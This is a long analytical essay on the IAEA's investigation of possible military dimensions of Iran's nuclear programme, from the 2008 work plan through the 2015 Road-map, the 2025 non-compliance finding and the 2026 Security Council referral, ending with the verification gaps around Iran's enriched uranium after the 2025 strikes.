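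Later in 2008, *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board of Governors* said that Iran had not provided all the access to documents and individuals that the Secretariat had requested. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IAEA offered to discuss ways for Iran to show that the work was not nuclear while protecting its military secrets, but Iran did not supply the information. Iran stopped engaging substantively on the subject in August 2008.

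Iran later tried to use the closure clause. In May 2011 Fereydoun Abbasi, the head of its atomic energy organisation, offered to receive the IAEA's questions once the agency had declared the work plan complete and made safeguards routine. The Director General, Yukiya Amano, refused because questions about weapons work were still open.

Albright and Shire were right about access and the danger in the closure clause. But the clause did not stop the IAEA from collecting new information, because the agency refused to treat the plan as complete. The order of the subjects was the bigger weakness, because Iran could show steady progress on the first six while leaving the most serious one until last.

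### The 2011 annex and the failed talks

On 8 November 2011, Amano sent the Board a report with a long annex on what the IAEA called "possible military dimensions" to Iran's nuclear programme. The annex divided the allegations into twelve areas, from management and procurement to the missile's firing system. ElBaradei had said in 2008 that the agency was still trying to establish whether the documents were authentic. Amano now judged the information "overall, credible". He reported that Iran had carried out work relevant to a nuclear explosive under a structured programme before the end of 2003, and that some of it "may still be ongoing".

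The change came partly because the IAEA had received more evidence from member states, including information about computer models of a bomb core that Iran had allegedly run in 2008 and 2009. By setting out its case in detail, the agency also gave Iran a fixed list of questions to answer.

Between January 2012 and May 2013, the IAEA and Iran held ten rounds of talks on a "structured approach", a document that would set out how to resolve the issues. The talks were about procedure and produced no concrete results. In September 2012 the Board called Iran's cooperation "essential and urgent". It had used the same words to North Korea in 1993 and found that country in non-compliance five weeks later. Iran had already been reported and sanctioned, so the Board had less left to threaten Iran with. In October 2013 the two sides agreed that the talks were deadlocked.

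### The Framework and the Road-map

On 11 November 2013 the IAEA and Iran signed a Framework for Cooperation, which divided the work into small practical measures. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), fifteen of the eighteen measures concerned Iran's declared nuclear programme, and Iran completed all fifteen before the end of 2014. These included a visit to the Gchine mine.

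Only three measures concerned possible weapons work. Iran completed the first, on detonators. In May 2014 it agreed to provide information on explosives research and neutron calculations by 25 August. By July 2015 it had held technical discussions with the IAEA on both subjects but had not completed either measure. Iran dealt with the easier subjects first, as it had under the work plan.

The next agreement between Iran and the IAEA worked much faster. On 14 July 2015, Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, usually called the Iran nuclear deal. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. On the same day, Iran and the IAEA signed a Road-map for settling the questions from the 2011 annex by the end of the year.

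| Deadline in 2015 | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Iran provides written explanations and documents | Iran provided them on the day |
| 15 September | The IAEA sends questions about anything ambiguous | It sent them on 8 September |
| 15 October | The two sides finish their meetings and technical measures | They met and visited sites between 15 September and 15 October |
| 15 December | The Director General gives the Board a final assessment | Amano issued it on 2 December |

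Two separate arrangements, which the IAEA treated as confidential, set out the details. One covered the remaining issues and the other covered Parchin, a military complex near Tehran.

The Road-map required Iran to answer by certain dates, but did not specify what would happen if its answers were unconvincing. Five months before they saw the assessment, the six powers also promised in the nuclear deal to submit a resolution to the Board aimed at closing the issue.

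### The sampling dispute at Parchin

The IAEA suspected that Iran had carried out explosive tests at Parchin in a large steel chamber. Member states reported that Iran had installed a cylinder there in 2000, then put up a building around it. The foreign expert's publications described a chamber that matched the cylinder's size and could contain an explosion of up to 70 kg of high explosive.

Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005, but the places they chose did not include this building. In February 2012 the IAEA asked to see it. Iran was no longer applying the Additional Protocol, so the agency could not use complementary access, and it did not request a special inspection.

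Satellite images then showed Iran covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, and demolishing five other structures nearby. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building, and earth-moving equipment scraped the ground over a wide area. Iran had known exactly which place the inspectors wanted to see, and they did not get in for three and a half years.

Under the 2015 arrangement, Iranian staff took the swipe samples at Parchin themselves. Critics of the nuclear deal compared this with letting a suspect collect the evidence. The IAEA replied that it had made sure the samples came from the right location and had kept control of them afterwards. Operators also take the samples in hot cells, where radiation is the problem, but that was not the case at Parchin. The procedure set an awkward precedent, even if it was technically sound.

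Amano and the head of the Department of Safeguards visited the building on 20 September. They found no chamber, but saw signs of recent refurbishment, an unusual floor and an incomplete ventilation system. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The samples contained no trace of explosives or their ingredients, which counted against that explanation. Two particles in the samples appeared to be processed natural uranium, but the IAEA considered these too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there.

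On 14 October Iran presented an aerial photograph to challenge the IAEA's satellite images. The agency obtained more images, which supported its view that a large cylinder had been at the site in summer 2000. It concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account, and that Iran's work there since 2012 had "seriously undermined" verification.

The delay probably hurt the investigation more than having Iran's own staff take the samples. Those samples still contradicted Iran's account, but years of rebuilding had left inspectors unable to establish what had happened in the building.

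### The final assessment

Amano's report of 2 December 2015 covered all twelve areas:

| Area | Iran's position | The IAEA's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Denied any coordinated weapons programme, but confirmed much of the information about the organisations involved | Before the end of 2003, Iran had a structure suitable for coordinating weapons-related work |
| Procurement | Had asked about a high-speed camera for conventional use but never bought it | No information about relevant purchase attempts after 2007 |
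| Nuclear material | Gave access to the Gchine mine | No indications of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had already admitted |
| Bomb components | Denied metalwork designed for nuclear devices and would not discuss similar work | No activity directly traceable to the uranium metal document or smuggled bomb designs |
| Detonators | Developed to prevent accidents, and later for oil wells | Relevant to a nuclear explosive, with growing civil and conventional uses |
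| Multipoint initiation | Developed for conventional munitions, never in a hemisphere | Relevant to a nuclear explosive, with few other uses |
| Hydrodynamic tests | The Parchin building stored chemicals | The evidence did not support this |
| Computer modelling | Denied modelling a nuclear device | Iran modelled one before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, but the calculations were incomplete |
| Neutron initiator | Denied any work on initiators set off by a shock wave | No firm conclusion, and one indicator was weaker than the IAEA had thought |
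| Preparing a nuclear test | None recorded | No new information since 2011 |
| Missile payload | Showed inspectors two workshops | The workshops existed and matched the documents |
| Firing system | None recorded in 2015 | No new information since 2011 |

The IAEA judged that Iran had made a coordinated effort on weapons-related work before the end of 2003 and continued some activities afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, though Iran had gained some of the skills and equipment it would need for a weapon. The agency had no credible indications of weapons-related work after 2009, and none that Iran had diverted nuclear material for weapons work.

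The Road-map's meetings settled little in some areas, including Iran's work on detonators. Iran had said it developed the detonators to prevent accidents, and in 2014 it gave the IAEA a list of five such accidents. The agency found that they did not fit the dates of the detonator programme and were unrelated to it. In October 2015 Iran listed six more accidents. These fitted the dates, but at least one did not appear to involve a detonator. The IAEA reported that Iran had still not explained its detonator work between 2000 and 2003.

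The IAEA's conclusions about nuclear material were also cautious, and left open the possibility that the AMAD Plan had possessed some uranium. The agency had information that kilograms of uranium metal had been available to the plan, though the plan had not used them. It judged that any such amount would have been small enough to fall within the normal uncertainties of accounting and measurement.

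### Closing the item without Iran's agreement

The Board held a special meeting on 15 December to consider the report. Amano told it that his assessment was "factual, technically sound and balanced", according to the IAEA. The Board adopted the resolution by consensus, noting that Iran had cooperated with the Road-map and declaring that "this closes the Board's consideration" of the outstanding issues.

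Iran had not accepted the assessment and had denied throughout that the coordinated effort existed. The Road-map allowed it to respond in writing, and it sent a summary of its own evaluation on 7 January 2016, according to the IAEA's *Communication dated 7 January 2016 received from the Permanent Mission* (2016). The Board had already closed the item by then.

The Board could end its discussion without a confession from Iran because it needed only an assessment from the Secretariat. The resolution asked the Director General to report again if he had reasonable grounds for concern about Iran's compliance with its safeguards obligations or the nuclear deal. It did not endorse Iran's account or declare the twelve areas resolved.

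The Board also had no clear basis for a new finding of non-compliance. Much of the alleged work involved no nuclear material, and the IAEA had found no credible indications of diversion. The Board could have criticised Iran's conduct at Parchin more severely, but another finding of non-compliance would have threatened the nuclear deal. The earlier Security Council resolutions ended on 16 January 2016, after the IAEA had verified that Iran had taken the steps the deal required.

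### Did the negotiated plans help?

The case for negotiating is that it produced answers. Under the work plan, the IAEA settled six subjects in about six months. Under the Road-map, inspectors entered the building at Parchin, saw workshops that Iran had refused to show them, and examined examples of its explosive devices. The ten rounds of talks before the Framework had achieved none of this. The IAEA said the Road-map had led to "more substantive engagement".

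The case against this approach is that Iran was bargaining over questions it already had a duty to answer. In 2010 the Security Council had ordered Iran to provide access without delay, yet Iran obtained separate arrangements, an order of subjects that suited it and two promises that the questions would be closed. Iran also learned in advance what inspectors wanted to see. This mattered most at Parchin, where Iran used the time to rebuild the place they had asked to visit.

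The plans worked best when Iran had something to gain from meeting a deadline. After ignoring binding orders for years, Iran met every date in the Road-map when sanctions relief was near. But the incentive was to complete the steps rather than to answer truthfully, because a false answer delivered on time also met the deadline.

Closing the item in 2015 was still a reasonable decision. The coordinated work had apparently ended twelve years earlier, and limiting Iran's current programme was more urgent. Demanding a confession could have kept the item open indefinitely. However, the six powers made a mistake by promising to seek closure before they had read the assessment, because Iran then had little reason to improve its answers. They could have obtained the same deal while requiring the Board to list the questions that Iran had failed to answer.

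### The archive seized in 2018

In January 2018 Israeli agents took tens of thousands of pages of documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented some of them on 30 April and said they proved that Iran had lied about its weapons work. The next day, the IAEA (2018) restated its 2015 assessment unchanged.

Iran says the archive documents are forgeries. If they are genuine, they strengthen the finding that Iran had a coordinated programme before 2004. They also make Iran's cooperation under the Road-map look worse, because Iran had promised to provide the documents related to its explanations by August 2015, and the archive suggests it was keeping detailed records that it did not hand over. Such records would fit earlier reports that staff wrote up their work when the AMAD Plan ended.

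The archive did more to weaken the 2015 conclusions about nuclear material and how far Iran's weapons work had progressed. In May 2025 the IAEA made new claims about a metal disc of natural uranium, the production of explosively driven neutron sources, and an undeclared pilot plant at Varamin that operated between 1999 and 2003. If these claims are correct, Iran had gone beyond feasibility studies. Iran's permanent mission replied that the claims came from false Israeli documents and that photographs from a hostile government were not reliable evidence.

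The case no longer depends entirely on Israel's evidence, though Israel's hostility is a good reason to check that evidence. Inspectors themselves found processed uranium at Varamin and two other undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020. In 2024 the IAEA also reversed its 2014 judgement that the uranium discrepancy at Iran's JHL laboratory was within measurement uncertainty.

Iran argues that the IAEA had no right to reopen matters the Board had closed. It points out that the agency declared its questions about one site, Lavisan-Shian, closed in 2004. But the 2015 resolution ended only the Board's discussion of the 2011 annex. Iran's safeguards agreement still required it to declare all its nuclear material, including material left over from work that had ended years before.

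## How did uranium traces in Iran lead to the findings of 2025 and 2026?

In 2019 the IAEA asked Iran about possible nuclear material and activities at four undeclared places: Turquzabad, Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian. The questions came from the Secretariat's review of all its information on Iran, which by then included documents from the archive Israel had seized. Inspectors found processed uranium at three of the four places. Iran denied having any undeclared material, and the dispute led to a finding of non-compliance in June 2025 and a report to the Security Council in September 2026.

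### Four places that Iran had not declared

The IAEA summarised its view of each place in February 2025, and the Permanent Mission of Iran answered at length that June.

| Place | Access | Samples | Iran's explanation | IAEA's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad, Tehran | February 2019 | Natural, low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium | A district of warehouses and scrap; sabotage | A store for nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both |
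| Varamin | August 2020 | Processed uranium, consistent with conversion work | A sodium sulphate works; sabotage | A pilot plant for processing ore and converting uranium, 1999–2003 |
| Marivan, near Abadeh | 2020 | Processed uranium, including depleted uranium | A former mine, later used for destroying old munitions | Explosive experiments in preparation for using neutron detectors |
| Lavisan-Shian, Tehran | 2004 only | None of any use | Land cleared for an expressway | Drilling and chemical processing of natural uranium metal |

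The first site to attract attention was Turquzabad, which Netanyahu named in a speech at the United Nations in September 2018. From early November, satellite images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground there. Samples that inspectors took three months later contained particles of low-enriched uranium, some of them with uranium-236, a sign of uranium recycled from spent fuel.

The IAEA believes that containers from Varamin ended up at Turquzabad. But it also says that the work at Varamin cannot explain the enriched and depleted particles, so at least some of the contamination must have come from elsewhere. In its June reply, Iran mentioned uranium enriched up to 18% and said that neither side knew its origin.

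The two sides also disagree about what happened to the containers. The IAEA thinks workers dismantled some of them at Turquzabad and that others were taken away intact in 2018 to an unknown destination. In August 2023 Iran said workers had dismantled all of them there and promised information on where the remains had gone, but it had not provided any by February 2025. This is probably the easiest part of Iran's account to check, because a dismantled container leaves a lot of steel that inspectors could swipe.

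Iran at first refused access to Varamin and Marivan. On 19 June 2020 the Board called on it to cooperate fully, and on 26 August Iran and the IAEA agreed a joint statement that gave inspectors access to both places. Inspectors took samples at Varamin before the end of the month. Iran now says that the IAEA had given too little justification for its requests and that the visits were a voluntary gesture. The IAEA says it had supplied detailed information, and it counts the visits as complementary access under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was then applying provisionally. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, so if it had refused for a few more months, the IAEA would have lost its legal basis for the visits.

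Inspectors could not take useful samples at Lavisan-Shian because Iran had razed the site in late 2003 and early 2004, before they first saw it in June 2004. In 2021 the IAEA decided that another visit would have no value for verification.

### What "no longer outstanding" means

The IAEA stopped pursuing two of its four questions without accepting Iran's account. In January 2022 it told Iran that it regarded the Lavisan-Shian issue as "no longer outstanding at that stage". It saw little prospect of progress because Iran was not providing information, the site was gone, and nearly two decades had passed.

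In the spring of 2023, the IAEA stopped treating the depleted uranium particles found at Marivan as an outstanding issue, after Iran gave a possible explanation for them. The IAEA did not change its assessment of the explosive experiments there.

The same label therefore covers two different situations. Iran had at least offered an answer about the particles at Marivan, but it had offered none at Lavisan-Shian, and the destruction of that site was one of the IAEA's reasons for giving up. Another government could conclude that destroying a site works as well as explaining it. The IAEA reduced that risk by keeping its assessment on the record, and the Board cited Lavisan-Shian against Iran three years later.

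Iran treats the label "no longer outstanding" as proof that both matters are over. The IAEA disagreed in a comprehensive report of May 2025. According to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the agency stated explicitly that the label does not mean "resolved". A plainer label for Lavisan-Shian, such as "closed without an explanation", would have avoided some of this argument.

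### The Joint Statement and the withdrawn inspectors

In June 2022 the Board expressed "profound concern" about the three questions still open, and in November it called Iran's cooperation "essential and urgent". On 4 March 2023 Grossi and Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, agreed a Joint Statement. Iran said it was ready to provide more information and access concerning "the three locations". It would also voluntarily allow extra monitoring, with the details left to a technical meeting.

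Progress lasted about three months. Iran gave its explanation for Marivan and, by its own count, allowed nine cameras that its safeguards agreement did not require. Iran later claimed that the statement had not mentioned "any particular location or issue". The text does not name the locations, but the claim is still hard to reconcile with it.

One weakness of the statement was that it was vague about monitoring. In May 2024 Grossi was still presenting proposals for carrying out the statement. Technical talks planned for later that month did not take place because of what the IAEA called "special circumstances". Iran's president died in a helicopter crash that month. The IAEA also had to point out that Iran was obliged to explain the particles with or without a voluntary statement.

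In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, after recently removing another. Its safeguards agreement allows this, but the IAEA said Iran had used the right in a way that "directly and seriously" affected the agency's work, especially at the enrichment plants. Iran replied that 125 inspectors still worked in the IAEA's Iran office, and that it could not be expected to trust inspectors from the three European states that had acted against it in the Board.

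The complaint was about experience, which the number does not measure. An inspector who has visited an enrichment plant for years is more likely to notice that a pipe has moved. Iran also concedes that it removed inspectors because of how their governments had voted, not because of anything the inspectors had done.

In June 2024 the Board asked Iran to reverse the withdrawals and carry out the Joint Statement. That month Eslami told Grossi that the decision on the inspectors would stand. In a November resolution, the Board asked for a full assessment of any undeclared nuclear material in Iran, due by spring 2025. Iran says the resolution wrecked an arrangement on high-enriched uranium it had just reached with Grossi.

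### What the May 2025 report added

Grossi delivered the assessment on 31 May 2025. In it, the IAEA connected the four places, which it had previously presented largely as separate problems. It concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Marivan, Varamin and possibly other places had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had then kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment from this programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018.

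Albright and colleagues, who wanted the Board to report Iran to the Security Council, give the fullest public summary of the new details. The IAEA believes that at Lavisan-Shian in 2003, Iran at least twice drilled and processed natural uranium to make neutron initiators, then tested them in scaled-down implosion systems. The metal was part of about 10 kg that Iran had produced at JHL, the laboratory with the unresolved accounting discrepancy. Ten kilograms is only a thousandth of a significant quantity of natural uranium.

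Four explosive tests at Marivan in 2003 used full-scale hemispherical implosion systems. The IAEA also thinks Iran planned a "cold test" there, in which engineers explode a complete device with natural or depleted uranium in place of the weapons-grade core. It does not know whether the test took place. A housing for neutron detectors at Marivan was identical to one developed at Lavisan-Shian, one of the links between the two sites. Inspectors could not enter Marivan's control bunker in 2020, and Iran later demolished it.

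The IAEA described how workers cleaned up the Varamin plant in late 2003 and 2004. They sorted equipment by how contaminated it was and whether they might need it again, and packed it into 13 containers, five of which Iran considered "essential". If that is right, Iran was saving the means to resume the work as well as getting rid of evidence.

The IAEA also reported conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions that inspectors were planning to ask. Iran called this slander. The accusation is serious because a government that has seen the questions in advance can tailor its account to them.

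The IAEA had no credible indication of an undeclared structured programme in Iran at the time of the report. It also could not tell whether the old uranium had been used up, had been mixed with declared material, or was still outside safeguards.

### Iran's answer

Iran replied three days later, in the June note. It argued that the Board had closed all questions about its past in 2015, that the new claims came from fabricated Israeli documents, and that the IAEA had never shown any diversion.

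The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, called the first argument unconvincing. Its *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* accepts that the IAEA connected the four places to work covered by the 2015 assessment, but rightly says that the agency was accounting for nuclear material, not reopening its investigation into weapons work.

The argument about sources is weak against the particle evidence, because inspectors collected the particles themselves. It is stronger against the claims about implosion tests, which rely much more on documents and photographs.

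Iran's alternative explanation for the particles is sabotage. Israeli agents removed an archive from Tehran, so they could conceivably have contaminated a warehouse there. But a saboteur would have had to plant several types of uranium at Turquzabad and contaminate Varamin as well. According to Iran's own note, the IAEA also found particles with the same signature at Turquzabad and JHL, which would make sabotage harder still. Iran gave no supporting details for this explanation until its security services reported "clues" shortly before the May report. In June 2023 it had said only that it had exhausted its efforts to find the source.

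The dispute was about undeclared material, but Iran cited the Secretariat's conclusion for 2024 that its *declared* material had remained in peaceful activities as evidence that there was no diversion. Iran also pointed out that it had received 493 of the 682 inspections the IAEA carried out that year in the 32 states of its category. These inspections are good evidence of cooperation at declared plants such as Natanz, but they do not help explain the particles at Turquzabad.

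Iran's complaint about procedure was stronger. It said it first learned of the claims about neutron initiators, the matching particles and a single structured programme from the report. If so, the IAEA gave the Board conclusions that Iran had not had a proper chance to answer. But Iran exaggerated by listing the disc of uranium metal among the new claims, since the IAEA had already described the disc in its February report.

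### The finding of 12 June 2025

The Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. According to the text published by the IAEA, the Board relied on three provisions:

- Under Article XII.C of the Statute, Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance.
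- Under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which corresponds to paragraph 19 of the model text, the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion.
- Under Article III.B.4 of the Statute, the IAEA's inability to give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

The Board noted the IAEA's conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. That conclusion did not include Marivan, evidently because the IAEA believed Iran had planned to use nuclear material there but could not say that Iran had done so.

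The Board based its non-compliance finding on Iran's conduct since 2019. This largely avoids the argument about 2015, because even if the Board had closed every older question, Iran would still have to explain the uranium that inspectors found in 2019 and 2020. The small quantities also matter less because the finding rests on conduct. South Korea had hidden small amounts of material too, but it eventually admitted the work and helped inspectors check its account.

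Iran could still resolve the dispute. The Board asked it to explain the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad, say where the material or equipment was now, and provide the documents and access needed to confirm its answers. If the IAEA could then report that the issues were no longer outstanding, the Board would not need to make any further decision on them.

As in 2005, the Board put off the report to the Security Council, saying it would deal with the report's "timing and content" later. Diplomats quoted in Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* said the report would require a second resolution, as it had in 2006.

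### Why the report took 15 months

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The Board was still waiting for Iran to explain the old uranium particles, and now it also needed Iran to let inspectors back into its main nuclear plants.

France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States later described the delay as patience. In their joint statement to the Board, published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they said the Board had deferred its report in June and September 2025 and again in March 2026 to give Iran time to change course. The Board had also adopted resolutions on Iran in November 2025 and June 2026 without making the report.

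European governments could also put pressure on Iran through the "snapback" mechanism in the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal. If a party to the deal notified the Council of significant non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. A veto by any permanent member would let the sanctions return, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the mechanism in August 2025. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*, though several states dispute that their return was valid.

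This probably made the Board's report less urgent, since the main penalty the Council might have imposed was already back in place, at least according to Western governments. The four governments did not give this as a reason.

| Date | The Board's decision | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance, postponed the report | 19–3–11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demanded full compliance, restored Grossi's mandate to report under the revived Council resolutions | 19–3–12 |
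| 10 June 2026 | Regretted that Iran had not corrected its non-compliance, again left the timing open | 21–3–10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23–3–8 |

Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports the November vote, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the text of the June 2026 resolution, records the vote on it. The Board's membership changes each year after the General Conference in September, so the same 35 states were members for the last three votes. The increase from 19 to 23 therefore means some governments changed their minds.

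Waiting won votes, as it had in 2005 and 2006, but it did not get Iran to cooperate. According to the four governments, Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the period before the September meeting.

The delay is also harder to defend legally than the one in 2005–2006. The Board waited 454 days after finding non-compliance before reporting it, compared with 133 days in the earlier case. The four governments that had proposed the resolution postponing the report told the Board in September 2026 that reporting was a "mandatory obligation". Postponing it repeatedly for more than a year comes close to treating that obligation as optional.

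### The referral and the Security Council

The resolution of 9 September 2026 passed, with Russia, China and Niger voting against it. One of the Board's 35 members could not vote because it was behind on its payments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports that the Board asked Grossi to send the new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

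Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool" and said that American and Israeli attacks had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". The attacks may excuse some of Iran's failures since then, but they do not explain those on which the Board based its finding. According to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, that finding came before the war and concerned the uranium traces.

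Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter, the Arms Control Association reports. The legal objection is weak, because the June 2025 finding was still in force and the Board had yet to report it. Opponents could more reasonably attack the finding itself, or question why the sponsors invoked the duty to report it only after 15 months. The charge of politicisation has more substance, since the sponsors included a government at war with Iran.

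The sponsors said that diplomacy remained possible. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they hoped that Iran would choose a different path, "as we have seen elsewhere in the Board this week". They evidently meant Syria, which the Board declared no longer non-compliant on the same day. On 24 September Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a wider agreement. Iran's foreign minister and an American envoy had indirect contact in New York that week, but the deadlock continued.

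The Security Council had taken no publicly reported action on the referral by early October 2026. Its sanctions committee was already paralysed when the referral arrived, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026). Russia and China had disputed the return of the sanctions since 2025, and either can veto new ones.

A month of inaction would mean little on its own, since the Council also took months to act on the Board's 2006 report. But Russia and China voted for that report in the Board and against this one.

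## What can inspectors conclude after monitoring has been lost?

While the Security Council took no action on the referral, Iran kept inspectors out of the plants that Israel and the United States had bombed. The IAEA had measured most of the enriched uranium there, but it no longer knows where that uranium is or how much remains. It calls this a loss of *continuity of knowledge*, a break in its record of where material and equipment are. A later visit can repair only some of these breaks.

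### How seals and cameras preserve a measurement

An inspector weighs a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride and samples the gas to find out what the cylinder contains at that moment. The inspector then closes it with a numbered seal to avoid repeating the work on every visit. Anyone could break the seal, but nobody can open the cylinder without breaking it, and a replacement should not match the IAEA's record of the original. If the seal is intact a month later, the inspector can still rely on the old measurement.

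Cameras record movement by photographing a storeroom or an exit at intervals, and inspectors compare the pictures with the operator's records. If a camera fails for a week, intact seals can show that the cylinders stayed shut. If a seal breaks by accident, the pictures may show what happened. When both fail, inspectors have to measure the cylinder again.

Repeated inventories limit how long a loss can go unnoticed. For high-enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to check every month.

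### What a later visit can repair

Suppose a store holds ten measured cylinders of uranium and the IAEA loses its seals and cameras there for six months. If inspectors then find the same ten cylinders, with the same weight, enrichment and traces of other isotopes, they can conclude that the declared uranium is all there. They cannot rule out other activity during those six months, because the operator could have enriched undeclared uranium in the plant next door and taken the product away without touching the declared stock.

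Re-establishing how much material a state has is harder if some of it is gone. After an air raid, a state may present nine cylinders of uranium hexafluoride and say that the tenth burst. The compound reacts with moisture in the air, leaving residues that would be hard to collect from rubble and weigh. Swipe samples could confirm that uranium had escaped, but not how much.

Centrifuges are even harder to account for, because inspectors cannot draw up a material balance for machines as they can for uranium. They can count the centrifuges a state shows them, but they cannot tell from that count how many it built. If workshops could make 100 centrifuges a month (an invented figure) and inspectors were away for 52 months, the state could have made 5,200. If it shows them 4,000, they can check production records and purchases of carbon fibre, but they will probably end up with a range for the total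 built instead of an exact number.

### Iran's centrifuge workshops since 2021

Iran's workshops went unmonitored for about that long before the strikes of June 2025. An ordinary safeguards agreement does not cover routine monitoring of workshops that hold no nuclear material, but the 2015 nuclear deal did. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring.

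At first the cameras kept running, and under a temporary understanding with the IAEA, Iran kept the recordings and would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. This arrangement could have preserved the IAEA's knowledge only if the recordings were complete. In June 2021 sabotage at a workshop in Karaj destroyed a camera, and its recording was missing afterwards. In June 2022, after the Board criticised Iran over the uranium traces, Iran removed 27 cameras. It let the IAEA put some back in 2023, but inspectors did not get those recordings either.

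Before the strikes, the IAEA had already told its Board that it would not be able to restore its knowledge of centrifuge production. According to its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the IAEA cannot provide any information on how many centrifuges Iran now has. That gap was already more than four years old when the bombing began, so the war did not cause it.

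### The strikes and the Cairo agreement

The IAEA lost track of the uranium much more suddenly. Before June 2025, inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost daily. On 13 June, as the bombing began, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. According to the IAEA, Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of material. Iran has not said where the material is, so the IAEA cannot rule out that Iran moved some of it.

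The IAEA stopped its inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July a new Iranian law suspended cooperation until the Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions were met. In August Iran proposed to consider each inspection request separately. It also offered to report on the damaged plants within a month of concluding a new arrangement, after which the two sides would negotiate further. Grossi answered that the existing agreement remained in force.

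On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo. Iran would report on the damaged plants and their material "at the earliest possible time", and the IAEA would continue to give notice of inspections at the undamaged plants. The two sides would also review how to inspect each plant. Unlike the 2015 Road-map, the agreement set no date for the report the IAEA needed most, and Iran never submitted it.

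Iran said it would suspend the agreement when UN sanctions returned later that month, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, after the Board demanded information about the uranium, but some inspections continued. The IAEA reported that by late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once since the strikes, all except an unfinished power station without nuclear material. They had not entered any of the damaged plants.

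The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped its work a second time. Since then it has inspected only the Bushehr power plant. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) mentions one recent visit, on 12–15 September. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published a Persian text of the IAEA's November report, also describes inspection work there in October. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, so these visits do not help locate the near-weapons-grade uranium.

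On 17 June Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which a final deal would settle what to do with the enriched uranium. One option was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision, which would have given inspectors a chance to measure and account for it. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

### The unverified stockpile

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 9,040.5 kg as uranium hexafluoride. The masses in the table are for uranium alone. The other figures are upper limits because the IAEA gives only the highest enrichment in each group.

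| Enriched up to | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 0.5 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |

In the first row, 440.9 kg × 0.60 is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. The other rows use the 75 kg threshold for uranium enriched to less than 20%. The 60% material is less than a twentieth of the hexafluoride, but it accounts for about two-thirds of the significant quantities.

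When monitoring stopped, the IAEA knew this part of the stock well. It had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg and estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' operating records. Those 8 kg contain at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity.

The larger uncertainty is what happened afterwards. If Iran presented 400 kg and said that bombs had destroyed the rest, the missing 40.9 kg would contain almost exactly one significant quantity. Inspectors would have to determine from the wreckage whether the bombs had really destroyed that much.

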